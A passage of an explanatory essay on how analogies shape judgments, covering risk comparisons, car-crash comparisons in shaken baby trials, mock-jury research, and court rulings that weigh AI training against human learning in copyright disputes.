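| 3 | The peak risk, or all causes of the same harm | The plant's share of local lung cancer |
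| 4 | Costs, benefits, or another specific cause of the same harm | Emissions or natural radon gas |
| 5 | An unrelated risk | Emissions or driving to the meeting |

The comparison of reactors with meteors belongs at the bottom of the manual's ranking of risk comparisons. The manual warns that telling people a factory's emissions are less risky than driving to the meeting is almost guaranteed to provoke outrage unless they already trust the speaker. The audience will hear that the smaller risk must be acceptable and that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. Driving is also voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control, unlike breathing the emissions.

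This ranking came from experience rather than experiments. Roth, Morgan and colleagues tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990) by asking four diverse groups to judge 14 example statements from the manual. They found no correlation between the groups' judgments and the predicted ranking.

Slovic and Covello, two of the manual's three authors, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They acknowledged that the comparison with unrelated risks had done surprisingly well, but pointed out that participants had imagined advising a plant manager who was about to address a concerned but not hostile community. The statement was also explicitly meant only to put the risk in context, and did not argue that the risk was acceptable. Sandman, the third author, conceded in 2001 that research had not supported all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants"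 conclusions, but stood by the warning about the worst comparisons, especially when people are already angry.

### Peanut butter and asbestos

Slovic and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 117 people recruited through a newspaper advertisement acted as jurors in the case of a company accused of exposing a school to unreasonable risk from asbestos. Everyone read that attending the school for three years added 0.23 deaths per million people over a lifetime. A second group also saw a table that gave 11 deaths per million for daily consumption of peanut butter, which can contain a natural poison, and 170 for a daily diet soda with saccharin. A third group saw the table and then a critique of it.

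| Information | People | Perceived risk (1–7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| With the comparison table | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| With the table and critique | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

It seems that the comparison changed many verdicts and the critique then changed them back. In testimony, the critic listed the disanalogies: asbestos levels could be much higher during repairs, children had no choice about attending, and accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one.

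Since the first two groups were small, the true effect of the comparison could be much smaller than 24 points. The table also came with testimony from an expert who said he would not worry about sending his own family to the school, so some of the drop in guilty verdicts may reflect trust in him rather than what people learned from the numbers.

The first group saw the table after giving their verdicts. Twenty-one of the 30 then lowered their rating of the risk, but only two switched from guilty to not guilty. For most of these people, the comparison made the danger seem smaller without changing their view of whether the company should have imposed it, which is what a comparison meant to inform should do. They may also have kept their verdicts because they wanted to be consistent.

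### The need for a reference point

People who defend risk comparisons argue that a small probability means little on its own. According to the manual, most people know how long three feet is but have no such grasp of a lifetime risk of 0.047. The mock trial supports this argument, because jurors who saw only the figure of 0.23 per million rated the asbestos risk to schoolchildren close to moderate, while technical analyses generally treat it as very small.

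People also make their own comparisons when experts don't offer one. Bostrom (2008), in *Lead is like mercury*, reviewed studies in which people reasoned about unfamiliar dangers from ones they knew. Some compared lead paint to radon and others compared it to mercury, and they judged ways of dealing with it differently as a result. Someone who thinks of radon, a gas, might decide to ventilate the house, which won't remove lead dust from the floor. People also often understood smallpox through chickenpox, a much milder disease. If an expert offers no comparison, people may therefore rely on a worse one, chosen for its surface likeness.

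So the expert should usually offer a reference point, but it need not be an unrelated danger. A later study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quoted in Atomic Insights' *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences*, compared the cancer risk from reactor accidents with the commission's safety goal and with Americans' general risk of dying of cancer. Both comparisons are limited to cancer, so they don't hide delayed deaths as the meteor table did, but they can still mislead if the estimate of accident risk is wrong.

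A country that doesn't build a reactor usually gets the electricity from something else, which in 1975 often meant coal. Congress therefore needed to compare reactors with other power sources rather than with meteors. Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government assess the risks of those sources by the same methods. A table of the results, with a range for each figure and delayed deaths included, would have been less memorable than the meteor comparison, but legislators could have used it to decide what to build.

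## Shaking injuries compared with car crashes in front of juries

In shaken baby trials, prosecution experts have told jurors that a baby's injuries took as much force as a car crash or a fall from an upstairs window. Doctors had been comparing shaking with car crashes for more than a decade before anybody measured the force of shaking, whereas the comparison of reactors with meteors rested on calculations that other engineers could check.

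These trials depend heavily on experts. A baby collapses or has a seizure while alone with one adult. Doctors find bleeding between the brain and the skull (a subdural hematoma), bleeding at the back of the eyes, and signs that the brain isn't working normally. Lawyers call this combination the triad. Often the child has no bruises and nobody else saw what happened. The legal scholar Deborah Tuerkheimer wrote that in such a case the expert "is the case", a passage the Michigan Supreme Court quoted in 2015.

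### A sled, a flask and a warning to parents

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Darryl Nieves* (2025) traces the comparison to an experiment on whiplash. In 1968 the neurosurgeon Ayub Ommaya secured anesthetized monkeys to a wheeled carriage and struck it from behind to mimic a rear-end collision. The whiplash caused concussions and bleeding around the brain, even though nothing hit the monkeys' heads. Ommaya later said the experiment corresponded to a crash at 30 miles an hour.

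Three years later another neurosurgeon, Norman Guthkelch, used this result to explain why some battered children had bleeding around the brain but no marks on the head. He suggested that their parents might have shaken them. His only experiment was to shake and strike a round glass flask filled with fluid and dried coconut.

The radiologist John Caffey then collected cases in which somebody had supposedly shaken a baby, though several also involved blows. In 1974 he wrote that one shake might be less forceful than the whiplash in a car accident, but that repeated shaking "may be much more harmful to the brain". He gave no source for this, and called the evidence as a whole "manifestly incomplete and largely circumstantial".

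Caffey wanted to warn parents. His list of dangers included tossing a baby in the air, spinning it around and putting it in a baby bouncer, so he evidently thought that affectionate people could cause this damage by accident. In a courtroom, the comparison with a car crash suggests that anyone who did something so violent to a baby must have known it could cause harm.

The table shows the main inferences that a juror could carry over from a serious crash, and the evidence for each.

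| True of a serious crash | Conclusion about the baby | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The forces are enormous | The adult used enormous force | No measurements until 1987, which then found much smaller forces |
| It does far more damage than a tumble at home | A short fall can't explain the injuries | In tests with a doll, a one-foot fall rotated the head more sharply than shaking did |
| Anyone there would know it was dangerous | The adult knew, or meant, the harm | None, since measuring a force can't show what a person knew |
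| Serious injuries usually show at once | Whoever was with the baby did it | Disputed; Ommaya criticized the assumption that symptoms always follow quickly |

The second and fourth conclusions rule out an accident and identify a culprit, and the third supplies the state of mind that a serious charge usually requires. A juror could reach all of them from a single remark about a car crash.

### What the measurements showed

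The comparisons with a crash and with a fall make nearly the same claim. Thirty miles an hour is 13.4 meters per second, and an object reaches that speed after falling v²/2g = 9.2 meters, roughly the height of a third-floor window. (Here v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity.)

But speed alone doesn't determine the damage. A head moving at speed v that stops over a distance d slows at an average rate of v²/2d. After a fall from height h, this comes to h/d times gravity. If a baby's head falls 30 centimeters and a hard floor stops it within 5 millimeters, it slows at an average of 60 times gravity, or 60 g. If the neck holds the head back so that it stops from the same speed over 5 centimeters, the average is only 6 g. Shaking usually resembles the second case, unless the head hits something.

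In 1987, Ann-Christine Duhaime and colleagues took the first measurements of shaking. They put an accelerometer in a model of an infant, had people shake it as violently as they could, and then struck the back of its head against a metal bar or a padded surface. Peak acceleration averaged 9.29 g for shaking and 428.18 g for impact, about 46 times as much. The impacts reached the levels that had injured primates in earlier experiments, but shaking fell well below them.

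Duhaime's team also reviewed cases from a Philadelphia children's hospital. All 13 children who had died showed signs of a blow to the head, but in seven of them the signs were visible only at autopsy. The team concluded that shaking alone does not usually cause the most severe form of the syndrome. More likely, an adult shakes the child and then throws the child against a crib or another surface. If so, many of the accused adults had abused the child, but not in the way described to the jury.

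In the New Jersey case, an engineer named Chris Van Ee testified for the defense about a much gentler crash. If a car going five miles an hour hits one stopped at a red light, the driver's head might undergo 5 to 10 g. The figure for shaking is in that range. Either side can therefore compare shaking with a car crash, and the verdict may depend on whether jurors picture a crash at 30 miles an hour or a bump at a red light.

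The bump is closer to what Duhaime measured, but it could also mislead jurors. A shaken baby has a weaker neck than a driver and takes many jolts instead of one. Van Ee himself said that shaking can injure a baby's neck, and the two doctors who testified for the defense agreed that shaking is dangerous.

The measurements also depend on analogies, since a doll stands in for a baby and the injury threshold comes from monkeys. The prosecution's expert, the pediatrician Gladibel Medina, testified that the thresholds used throughout this research go back to Ommaya's study. Critics of the diagnosis therefore rely on the same monkey data as the doctors who first proposed it.

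Later experiments don't all agree. In 2003 Michael Prange and colleagues used a doll the size of a six-week-old and also found that shaking fell short of the threshold. Two other teams used dolls whose chins could hit their chests, or whose skulls could hit their backs, and found that shaking exceeded it. John Finnie's team shook lambs in two studies. In the first, two of the seven lambs had small bleeds around the brain, and in the second, the three lightest of nine died. Finnie's team still advised doctors to be cautious about diagnosing abuse without other evidence. In 2023 another group wrote that researchers had not agreed on whether shaking alone can cause the injuries and should re-evaluate the thresholds.

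These experiments are a strong reason not to tell jurors that science has matched shaking to a crash at 30 miles an hour, but they are weaker evidence that shaking can't cause the triad. Ommaya complained in 2002 that others had applied his work by analogy without realizing how fast the crashes were, though he accepted that repeated shaking could seriously injure a baby's brain.

### Pediatricians and their critics

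The American Academy of Pediatrics has preferred the term "abusive head trauma" since 2009, because the injuries can come from several kinds of force. In 2020 it still described shaken baby syndrome as a valid subset of that diagnosis. The academy and more than a dozen other medical societies endorse a 2018 consensus statement that there is "no controversy" about the diagnosis's medical validity, and that shaking alone, a blow alone or both together can cause the injuries.

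Pediatricians deny that they diagnose abuse from the triad alone. They say a team of specialists first looks for diseases and accidents that could explain the findings. They give particular weight to retinal bleeding when the spots are too numerous to count and spread through several layers of the retina. They also cite adults who have confessed to shaking a baby, and they worry that public doubt about the diagnosis will make people think shaking is safe.

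Critics reply that a process of elimination can't rule out causes that nobody has recognized, and that no test can confirm the diagnosis afterward. They also suspect that doctors reason in a circle, classifying cases as abuse because of certain signs and then citing those cases as proof that the signs indicate abuse. Guthkelch joined the critics in 2012, writing that nobody can infer shaking from this kind of bleeding alone.

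Confessions to shaking are hard to interpret. An innocent parent may confess under pressure, and a guilty one may admit to shaking a baby but not to hitting its head. Such partial admissions would produce many confessions to shaking alone even if blows caused nearly all the worst injuries.

Cases with witnesses avoid some of these problems. Kenneth Feldman and colleagues (2022) examined 23 cases in which a witness reportedly saw an adult shake a child without hitting the child against anything. Five of the children had the full triad, though two of them also had other signs of abuse, such as broken bones. Feldman's team concluded that shaking alone can cause typical injuries, but acknowledged that witnesses might be mistaken or protecting themselves.

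The consensus statement barely mentions Ommaya's crash experiment and relies mainly on clinical experience and confessions. A doctor can therefore drop the comparison with a car crash without giving up the diagnosis. But she then has no measured basis for telling jurors how violent the act was, and even less for suggesting what the adult must have known.

### The courts since 2024

In March 2000, a Texas court sentenced Andrew Roark to 35 years in prison over injuries to his girlfriend's 13-month-old baby. The state's highest criminal court overturned the conviction on October 9, 2024. It held that scientific knowledge had changed and that jurors who heard the new evidence would probably not have convicted him. It also found that the state's medical witnesses had contradicted one another about how the injuries happened, according to KERA News (2024). The district attorney later said he believed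 Roark was "actually innocent", the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

Robert Roberson, who was on death row in Texas, had a similar claim. The same pediatrician had testified for the prosecution at his trial and at Roark's, according to the Innocence Project, which argues that Roberson is innocent. Yet the court that overturned Roark's conviction had cleared the way for Roberson's execution without explaining why, The Intercept (2024) reported. Texas legislators stopped the execution at the last moment by subpoenaing him to testify.

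On October 9, 2025, a year after the Roark ruling, the court halted another attempt to execute Roberson. It sent his claim about the changed science back to the trial court, according to a summary by TDCAA (2025), the Texas prosecutors' association. The order did not decide whether his conviction should stand.

Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a trial judge should have admitted Van Ee's testimony for a woman convicted in 2005. The court rejected the idea that the diagnosis could be separated from biomechanics, the study of forces on the body.

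New Jersey went furthest in restricting this testimony. Darryl Nieves's son, born about 15 weeks early, had three seizure-like episodes at 11 months old, the first while he was alone with his father. Doctors found bleeding around the child's brain and in his eyes, but no bruises or neck injury. Medina concluded that somebody had shaken him. On November 20, 2025, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled six to one that she could not tell a jury this in Nieves's case or in a second one like it.

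New Jersey's rule at the time required general acceptance in every relevant scientific field. The court decided that biomechanics was one of those fields, largely because the theory had grown out of Ommaya's experiment. The prosecution had not shown that biomechanical engineers accepted the theory. The ruling covers shaking without signs of impact. Prosecutors can still present other evidence of abuse, and they can offer the theory again if the science improves.

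A better reason for the court to consult engineers is that "shaking tore the veins in this baby's head" is a claim about forces. The theory's history is a weaker reason, because a theory can start from a poor analogy and still turn out to be true. Franklin's reasoning about lightning was right even though he lacked a proper causal account.

Bloomberg Government's *NJ Bans ‘Shaken Baby Syndrome’ Evidence in Nationwide First* (2025) describes the ruling as the first of its kind by a state. Lawyers elsewhere soon began citing it, according to SADO's *New Jersey Supreme Court opinion*, a guide from Michigan's appellate public defenders. The dissenting judge, Rachel Wainer Apter, wrote that every other state admits such testimony and that the majority had let a few engineers veto the view of every major medical society involved. She would have let the jury weigh the competing experts' testimony.

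### What jurors do with unfamiliar science

Researchers have tested whether jurors can weigh competing experts, though with other kinds of evidence. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware and formed them into 60 mock juries. The jurors watched a filmed bank robbery trial based on a real case. The police had found two hairs in the robber's discarded sweatshirt, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's.

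Most of the jurors had never heard of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. It identifies people much less precisely than ordinary DNA, which comes from the cell nucleus, because everyone in the same maternal line shares it. Before the trial, 64% of jurors rated DNA evidence as extremely reliable, compared with 14% for expert testimony in general. It was natural for them to reason about mitochondrial DNA from the DNA they knew, but risky, because they might easily have assumed that a mitochondrial match identifies one man.

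Few did. After the testimony, 89% knew that nuclear DNA is better at proving identity. The researchers had also planted a false lead, a half-brother who shared the defendant's father but not his mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts explained that the half-brother's mitochondrial DNA would differ, but after deliberation 90% of the jurors realized that the hairs' DNA could not have come from him.

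Discussion helped somewhat. The share who knew that mitochondrial DNA doesn't come from both parents rose from 84% to 89%. As in Xie's experiment on emissions, one person who understood the point could easily explain it to the others.

The jurors probably did well because both experts and both lawyers had told them about the main difference between the two kinds of DNA. Jurors in shaken baby trials have often heard from only one side. The Michigan court that quoted Tuerkheimer granted a new trial because the defense lawyer had consulted only one doctor, who said he was the wrong person for the job, and had looked no further.

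The mock jurors had more trouble when the experts disagreed. The prosecution's expert testified that one in 5,072 white men would match the hairs. The defense expert objected that a person's mitochondrial DNA can vary slightly from cell to cell, so the calculation should also include near matches. About two-thirds of the jurors accepted this objection on the final questionnaire. But in the recorded discussions, some dismissed it for the irrelevant reason that the defendant's own samples showed no such variation.

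One juror concluded that there was a "99.98%" chance that the hairs were the defendant's. That figure is 1 − 1/5,072, the share of men who would not match. If 50,000 white men could have left the hairs, about ten men besides the defendant would match, so with no other evidence the chance that the hairs were his would be about one in eleven.

### Cross-examination and opposing experts

The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that if judges let weak science into a trial, cross-examination and opposing evidence would help jurors recognize its flaws. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, by the psychologist Margaret Kovera, summarizes three decades of experiments on whether this is true.

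In one experiment, judges read about a study that a psychologist wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. Some versions of the study had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, but judges were as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one. When lawyers read the same materials, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, whether or not it was flawed. Jurors in other experiments also failed to notice missing control groups, confounding factors, and researchers whose expectations might have affected the results.

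Caffey's papers also lacked control groups. He collected cases of babies he thought someone had shaken, but did not compare them with babies who had similar bleeding for other reasons. If jurors don't notice this, someone has to point it out, and the experiments suggest that how that person explains it matters.

| Attempt to correct the expert | Problem with the research | Effect on jurors |
|---|---|---|
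| Cross-examination | No control group | Helped them see the problem |
| Cross-examination | A measure that didn't capture what it was meant to | No help |
| Cross-examination | An unreliable psychological test | No help |
| Opposing expert, speaking only | Flawed study | They doubted both experts |
| Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | Flawed study | Helped them see the problem |

Jurors who doubt both experts may acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case, but they would do so even if the prosecution's expert were right. Proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge run the same risk. The visual demonstration worked better because it showed jurors each flaw and how it undermined the conclusion. In a shaken baby trial, a defense expert could do something similar with a chart of the measured accelerations for shaking, a bump at a red light and a blow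 to the head.

Cross-examination did expose a gap in the New Jersey case. When a defense lawyer asked Medina to explain the forces of acceleration and deceleration, she said that the head moves in different planes and acknowledged that she could not explain further. But she was testifying before a judge, who had to decide whether the science was reliable enough for a jury to hear. Jurors might have paid more attention to her experience with abused children. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) reported that a forensic examiner's background and experience strongly affected how persuasive people found the evidence. In the more realistic of its two experiments, whether the examiner's method had been scientifically tested made no difference.

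Judges are not obviously a better choice than juries, and they also use analogies when they rule on new technology. Hans (2025) notes in *Juries Judging Science* that only about 7% of federal judges majored in science or technology in college. In one large study, judges agreed with the jury's verdict in 78% of criminal trials. That is reassuring about juries in general, but if an analogy misled both the judge and the jury, they would agree on the wrong verdict.

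### Remembering things the expert never said

There is very little direct evidence on how a comparison with a car crash affects a jury, or on whether cross-examination can undo the effect. The mock trials in Kovera's review and in the DNA study did not compare the same testimony with and without an analogy. The closest experiment is Slovic's small mock trial about asbestos in a school, where a critique seemed to undo the effect of a risk comparison on the verdicts.

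Memory research suggests that the effect of such a comparison may be hard to undo. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar reported in 2002 that people who read about a situation and then about an analogous one tended to misremember the first. They thought they had read statements about it that they could only have inferred from the analogy. In 2005, Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen found that this happened even when the inference went against people's own opinions. Neither team tested jurors, who hear far more evidence and can correct one another.

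If the same thing happens in court, a juror who heard that shaking is like a car crash might later recall a doctor testifying that the father must have known what he was doing. Because the doctor never said this, the defense could not object to it and the judge could not strike it from the record. Hans recommends letting jurors take notes and ask questions during the trial. Other jurors could then check that memory against their notes, and a juror who asked the doctor how she knew the force was that great would hear the answer before deliberations began.

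## Judges comparing AI training to human learning

Jurors rarely have to explain how an analogy affected their verdict, but judges publish their reasons, so other judges can criticize the analogies they use. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California considered whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books without permission. On June 23, William Alsup compared training a language model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later, Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", though each judge ruled for the AI company in his case on the training question.

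In Alsup's case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, then bought and scanned millions of printed ones. In Chhabria's case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models, which Meta had trained partly on books from "shadow libraries", websites that give away books whether or not they are under copyright.

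### The fair use test

American law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than computer code.
3. How much of the work the person copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

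Judges have no formula for combining these, so they rely heavily on earlier cases. A judge may follow a case that resembles the present one, or "distinguish" it by naming a difference that matters. Hesse held that in a good analogy, the shared features must be causally connected to the conclusion. In law, the connection is usually to the purpose of the rule.

Judge Alsup, for example, had to address a February 2025 ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. He distinguished that case because Ross's tool, like the competitor's, found existing court opinions, whereas Claude writes new text. Distinguishing earlier cases makes people look for differences, which Sieck's students seldom did when they justified a match between two stories.

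### An analogy that both sides could use

The authors brought up human learning first. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), they argued that training Claude was like using their books to train a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Law professors who supported the authors suing Meta argued similarly that people buy books to read and learn from, so if training is a kind of reading, it has no new purpose and the first fair use factor counts against Meta.

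Alsup drew the opposite conclusion. He called it unthinkable to make people pay each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He also reasoned that someone could memorize all the modern classics and write in a blend of their styles without breaking the law.

Each conclusion starts from a fact about human readers. They usually pay for a book or borrow a copy that someone else paid for, and they don't pay again for what they learn from it. The comparison can't show which fact should decide the case. Alsup used both when he ruled that training was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. He sent the claim over the pirated copies to trial, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle it.

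Chhabria rejected the comparison even on the first fair use factor, where it might have helped the authors. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives two reasons. First, a model learns statistical patterns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. Second, a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Meta built a tool that anyone can use to write, brainstorm or program. The first reason distinguishes training from reading but doesn't explain why the difference should matter to an author. The second matters more, and it favored Meta, because a tool that helps many people create new things serves one of copyright's goals.

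### Schoolchildren and the market for books

Alsup used the comparison to schoolchildren in his analysis of the fourth factor. The authors had warned that AI would produce an explosion of competing books. He assumed they were right, but said their complaint was no different from complaining that teaching children to write well would have the same result. Copyright law, he wrote, exists to advance original works, not to shield authors from competition.

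The table sets out the comparison part by part.

| Teaching a child to write | Training a language model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The child learns from other people's books | The model's weights change in response to other people's books | Broadly, though the mechanism differs |
| The child's stories reuse ideas and style, not whole passages | Users received no substantial copies of the plaintiffs' books | Yes, on the evidence in both cases |
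| Reading makes no new copies | The company makes many full copies | No |
| The child remembers some passages | The model may be able to reproduce some passages | Disputed |
| Learning takes years, and one writer produces a few books | One model can write for millions of people, quickly and cheaply | No |
| The child may become an author | The company owns a product | No |

Chhabria objected that one person with a language model could produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. Suppose readers buy 10 million romance novels a year, spread evenly over 1,000 new titles, so that each sells 10,000 copies. If writing courses produce 50 more novelists with one book each, average sales fall to about 9,500. If AI instead adds 9,000 titles that readers like just as much, average sales fall to 1,000, and many novelists will have to find other work. Chhabria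 called this kind of harm market dilution.

The phrase "inapt analogy" understates the strength of Alsup's position. Copyright protects an author's expression, but not ideas, style or a share of readers' attention. A writing school could train 9,000 novelists, and no established author could sue it for ruining the market. If each new book is lawful, it is hard to say how many would be unlawful together. Meta and the copyright scholar Matthew Sag made the related argument that a model's outputs should count as market harm only if they infringe copyright themselves. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* also defends the comparison, arguing that people learn from earlier works without replacing them.

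The best reply is that the legal test concerns the effect of copying. A writing school doesn't normally need to copy millions of whole books, so no one has to decide whether its copying is fair. Once a company has made the copies, the fourth fair use factor requires a judge to consider what would happen to the market if others did the same. Copyright is also meant to give people an incentive to write. Teaching children increases the number of people who might respond to that incentive, while large numbers of cheap substitutes weaken it. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the analogy absurd because of AI's speed and scale and its ability to memorize and repeat works.

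The legal question has no agreed answer, but we can still judge the analogies by whether they drew attention to the facts in dispute. Alsup assumed there would be an explosion of competing books, but he treated it as the same kind of competition that schoolchildren provide, which made its size irrelevant. No one in his court then had a reason to find out which authors would lose sales, or how many.

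Chhabria's order lists what the authors suing Meta would have needed to show:

- whether Llama could write whole books, or soon would
- whether those books would compete with theirs
- how many sales they would lose
- how much of the harm came from training on copyrighted books, since a model trained only on older, uncopyrighted books might also produce competitors.

Evidence can answer these questions, but the schoolchildren analogy leaves them out. Chhabria's preferred image, of a market flooded with AI books, has a problem too, because it implies an effect nobody had measured. He partly corrected for this by saying the effect would vary. He wrote that AI books probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but might stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

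### Why both companies won

Anthropic won on training because Alsup considered it "spectacularly" transformative and thought competition from new, non-infringing books didn't count. Meta won because the authors had barely argued market dilution, which Chhabria considered decisive. They left it out of their complaint, and one of their experts discussed it only briefly, citing reports of AI-written books on Amazon. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3's release.

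The authors suing Meta relied mainly on two other claims. They said Llama could repeat parts of their books, but neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks of them at a time. They also said Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing their books as training data, a kind of claim both judges rejected. Chhabria explained that it is circular, because any copier could have paid a fee, so every use would count as market harm.

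Chhabria wrote that his ruling covered only these thirteen authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He thought companies would have to pay in many circumstances. Looking only at who won would therefore miss most of the disagreement between the judges. Neither decision binds other judges in the same court, who can follow either approach or reject both.

### What a model remembers

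The comparison with human learning is least helpful on memorization. A trained model is in some ways like a person who knows a poem by heart, who hasn't made an illegal copy of it, and in some ways like a computer file of the poem, which can be an illegal copy.

A language model doesn't keep its training text in files. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Training adjusts the weights so that the text in the training data becomes more probable. The probability that the model will reproduce a passage of n tokens exactly, given the words before it, is

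P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of the correct token, given everything before it. If every p is 90%, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row is about 0.5%. If every p is 98.6%, the chance is about one in two. So a model can be good at predicting an author's next word and still be almost incapable of repeating a paragraph, and a modest improvement in prediction can change that.

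*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that larger models memorize more, that models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in the training data, and that longer prompts draw out more memorized text. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested whole books. One Llama model could reproduce 50-token excerpts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel at least half the time. For a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the case against Meta, the figure was 0.13%.

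Whether a model "contains" the books it learned from therefore depends on the model and the book. The evidence about Llama and the thirteen authors' books doesn't show how much of *Harry Potter* the model can reproduce.

Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word. He thought this made no difference, because other software filtered what reached users and the authors didn't claim that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. If it had, he wrote, this would be a different case. His analogy of a reader who memorizes the classics fits that reasoning, but it hides a risk that matters to authors. If the filters fail, or a company releases a model without them, people might be able to extract the books from the model, whereas nobody can download a human reader and do the same.

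### Songs in Munich and photographs in London

On November 4, 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its copyright claim about the images the model produced. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability could not lawfully import. Justice Joanna Smith disagreed because the model did not store Getty's photographs. She described its weights as the product of patterns and features learned during training.

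A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich reached a different conclusion about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had shown that simple prompts could make OpenAI's models produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs largely unchanged. OpenAI said its models stored no particular texts and only reflected what they had learned from the training data as a whole. The judges held that the lyrics were present in the models, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They considered this a form of copying, even though the lyrics were represented as probabilities. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the judges decided this did not cover keeping the lyrics in a model.

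The two rulings differ on whether a model holds copies, but they don't contradict each other about any particular work. The Munich judges could examine lyrics that the models had produced. Getty's remaining claim didn't depend on extracting its photographs from Stable Diffusion, because Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy. Image models can also memorize training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports recovering about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion after trying 350,000 of those that appeared most often in its training data. That share is tiny, but it would matter to anyone who owned one of the recovered images.

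Stability and OpenAI could both truthfully say that their models had learned patterns. But a sufficiently detailed pattern can be enough to reproduce the original, even though the word "learned" makes this sound like an alternative to storing a copy. The Munich evidence was more informative than any comparison with a human mind because it showed what the model produced when asked for the lyrics. Both decisions came from trial courts, so they don't settle the law even in their own countries.

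### The sculptor and the search engine

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the case Alsup distinguished from his own, involved a different analogy. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross trained its search tool on about 25,000 legal memos, whose writers had based many of the questions in them on Westlaw headnotes. To win, Thomson Reuters had to show that headnotes were original enough for copyright, even though the opinions they summarize are in the public domain.

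In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas left this question to a jury. He changed his mind after comparing the editor to a sculptor, as he explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025). Nobody can copyright a block of marble, but a sculptor creates something original by choosing what to cut away. He reasoned that an editor who picks one sentence out of a long opinion likewise makes a creative choice, even if every word is the court's.

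Comparing an editor to a sculptor helps people notice that selection can be creative. But a statue doesn't exist until someone carves it, whereas an editor quotes a sentence that a judge has already written. A sculptor can carve marble into almost any shape, while Westlaw's editors must be accurate and generally follow the court's language. The comparison therefore makes it easy to miss that American law may refuse copyright in the wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, a rule called merger.

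Bibas's decision depended less on his analogy between headnotes and sculpture than his explanation suggests. The analogy could not show who had copied whom. Bibas determined that by comparing the memo question, headnote and opinion for each of 2,830 headnotes. He ruled against Ross on the 2,243 where the question closely followed the headnote but not the opinion. He left headnotes that merely quoted an opinion, the hardest case for the analogy, for trial.

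Bibas used the sculptor only to decide whether headnotes were original, not whether training on them was fair. The comparison to human learning came up in Ross's appeal to the Third Circuit. According to the transcript of the June 11, 2026 hearing (*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2026), Ross's lawyer said the company had taught its model "how to think like a lawyer". Judge Restrepo asked how this was transformative from the user's perspective. Judge Bove asked several times how using Ross would differ from logging into Westlaw, and eventually got the answer that, for someone looking for a case, "at some level, they're the same". Both judges were asking what customers could do with the model, but the lawyer's phrase described its internal workings.

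On September 29, the court ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her opening summary of the reasons relies on the originality of the headnotes and on Ross's use of them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. The summary doesn't compare the software to a human learner. In a footnote, she explained the technology literally, as a program that analyzes examples of inputs paired with outputs until it can recognize which outputs suit which inputs. That explanation is enough to understand the dispute, and it doesn't suggest that the program deserves a student's freedom to learn.

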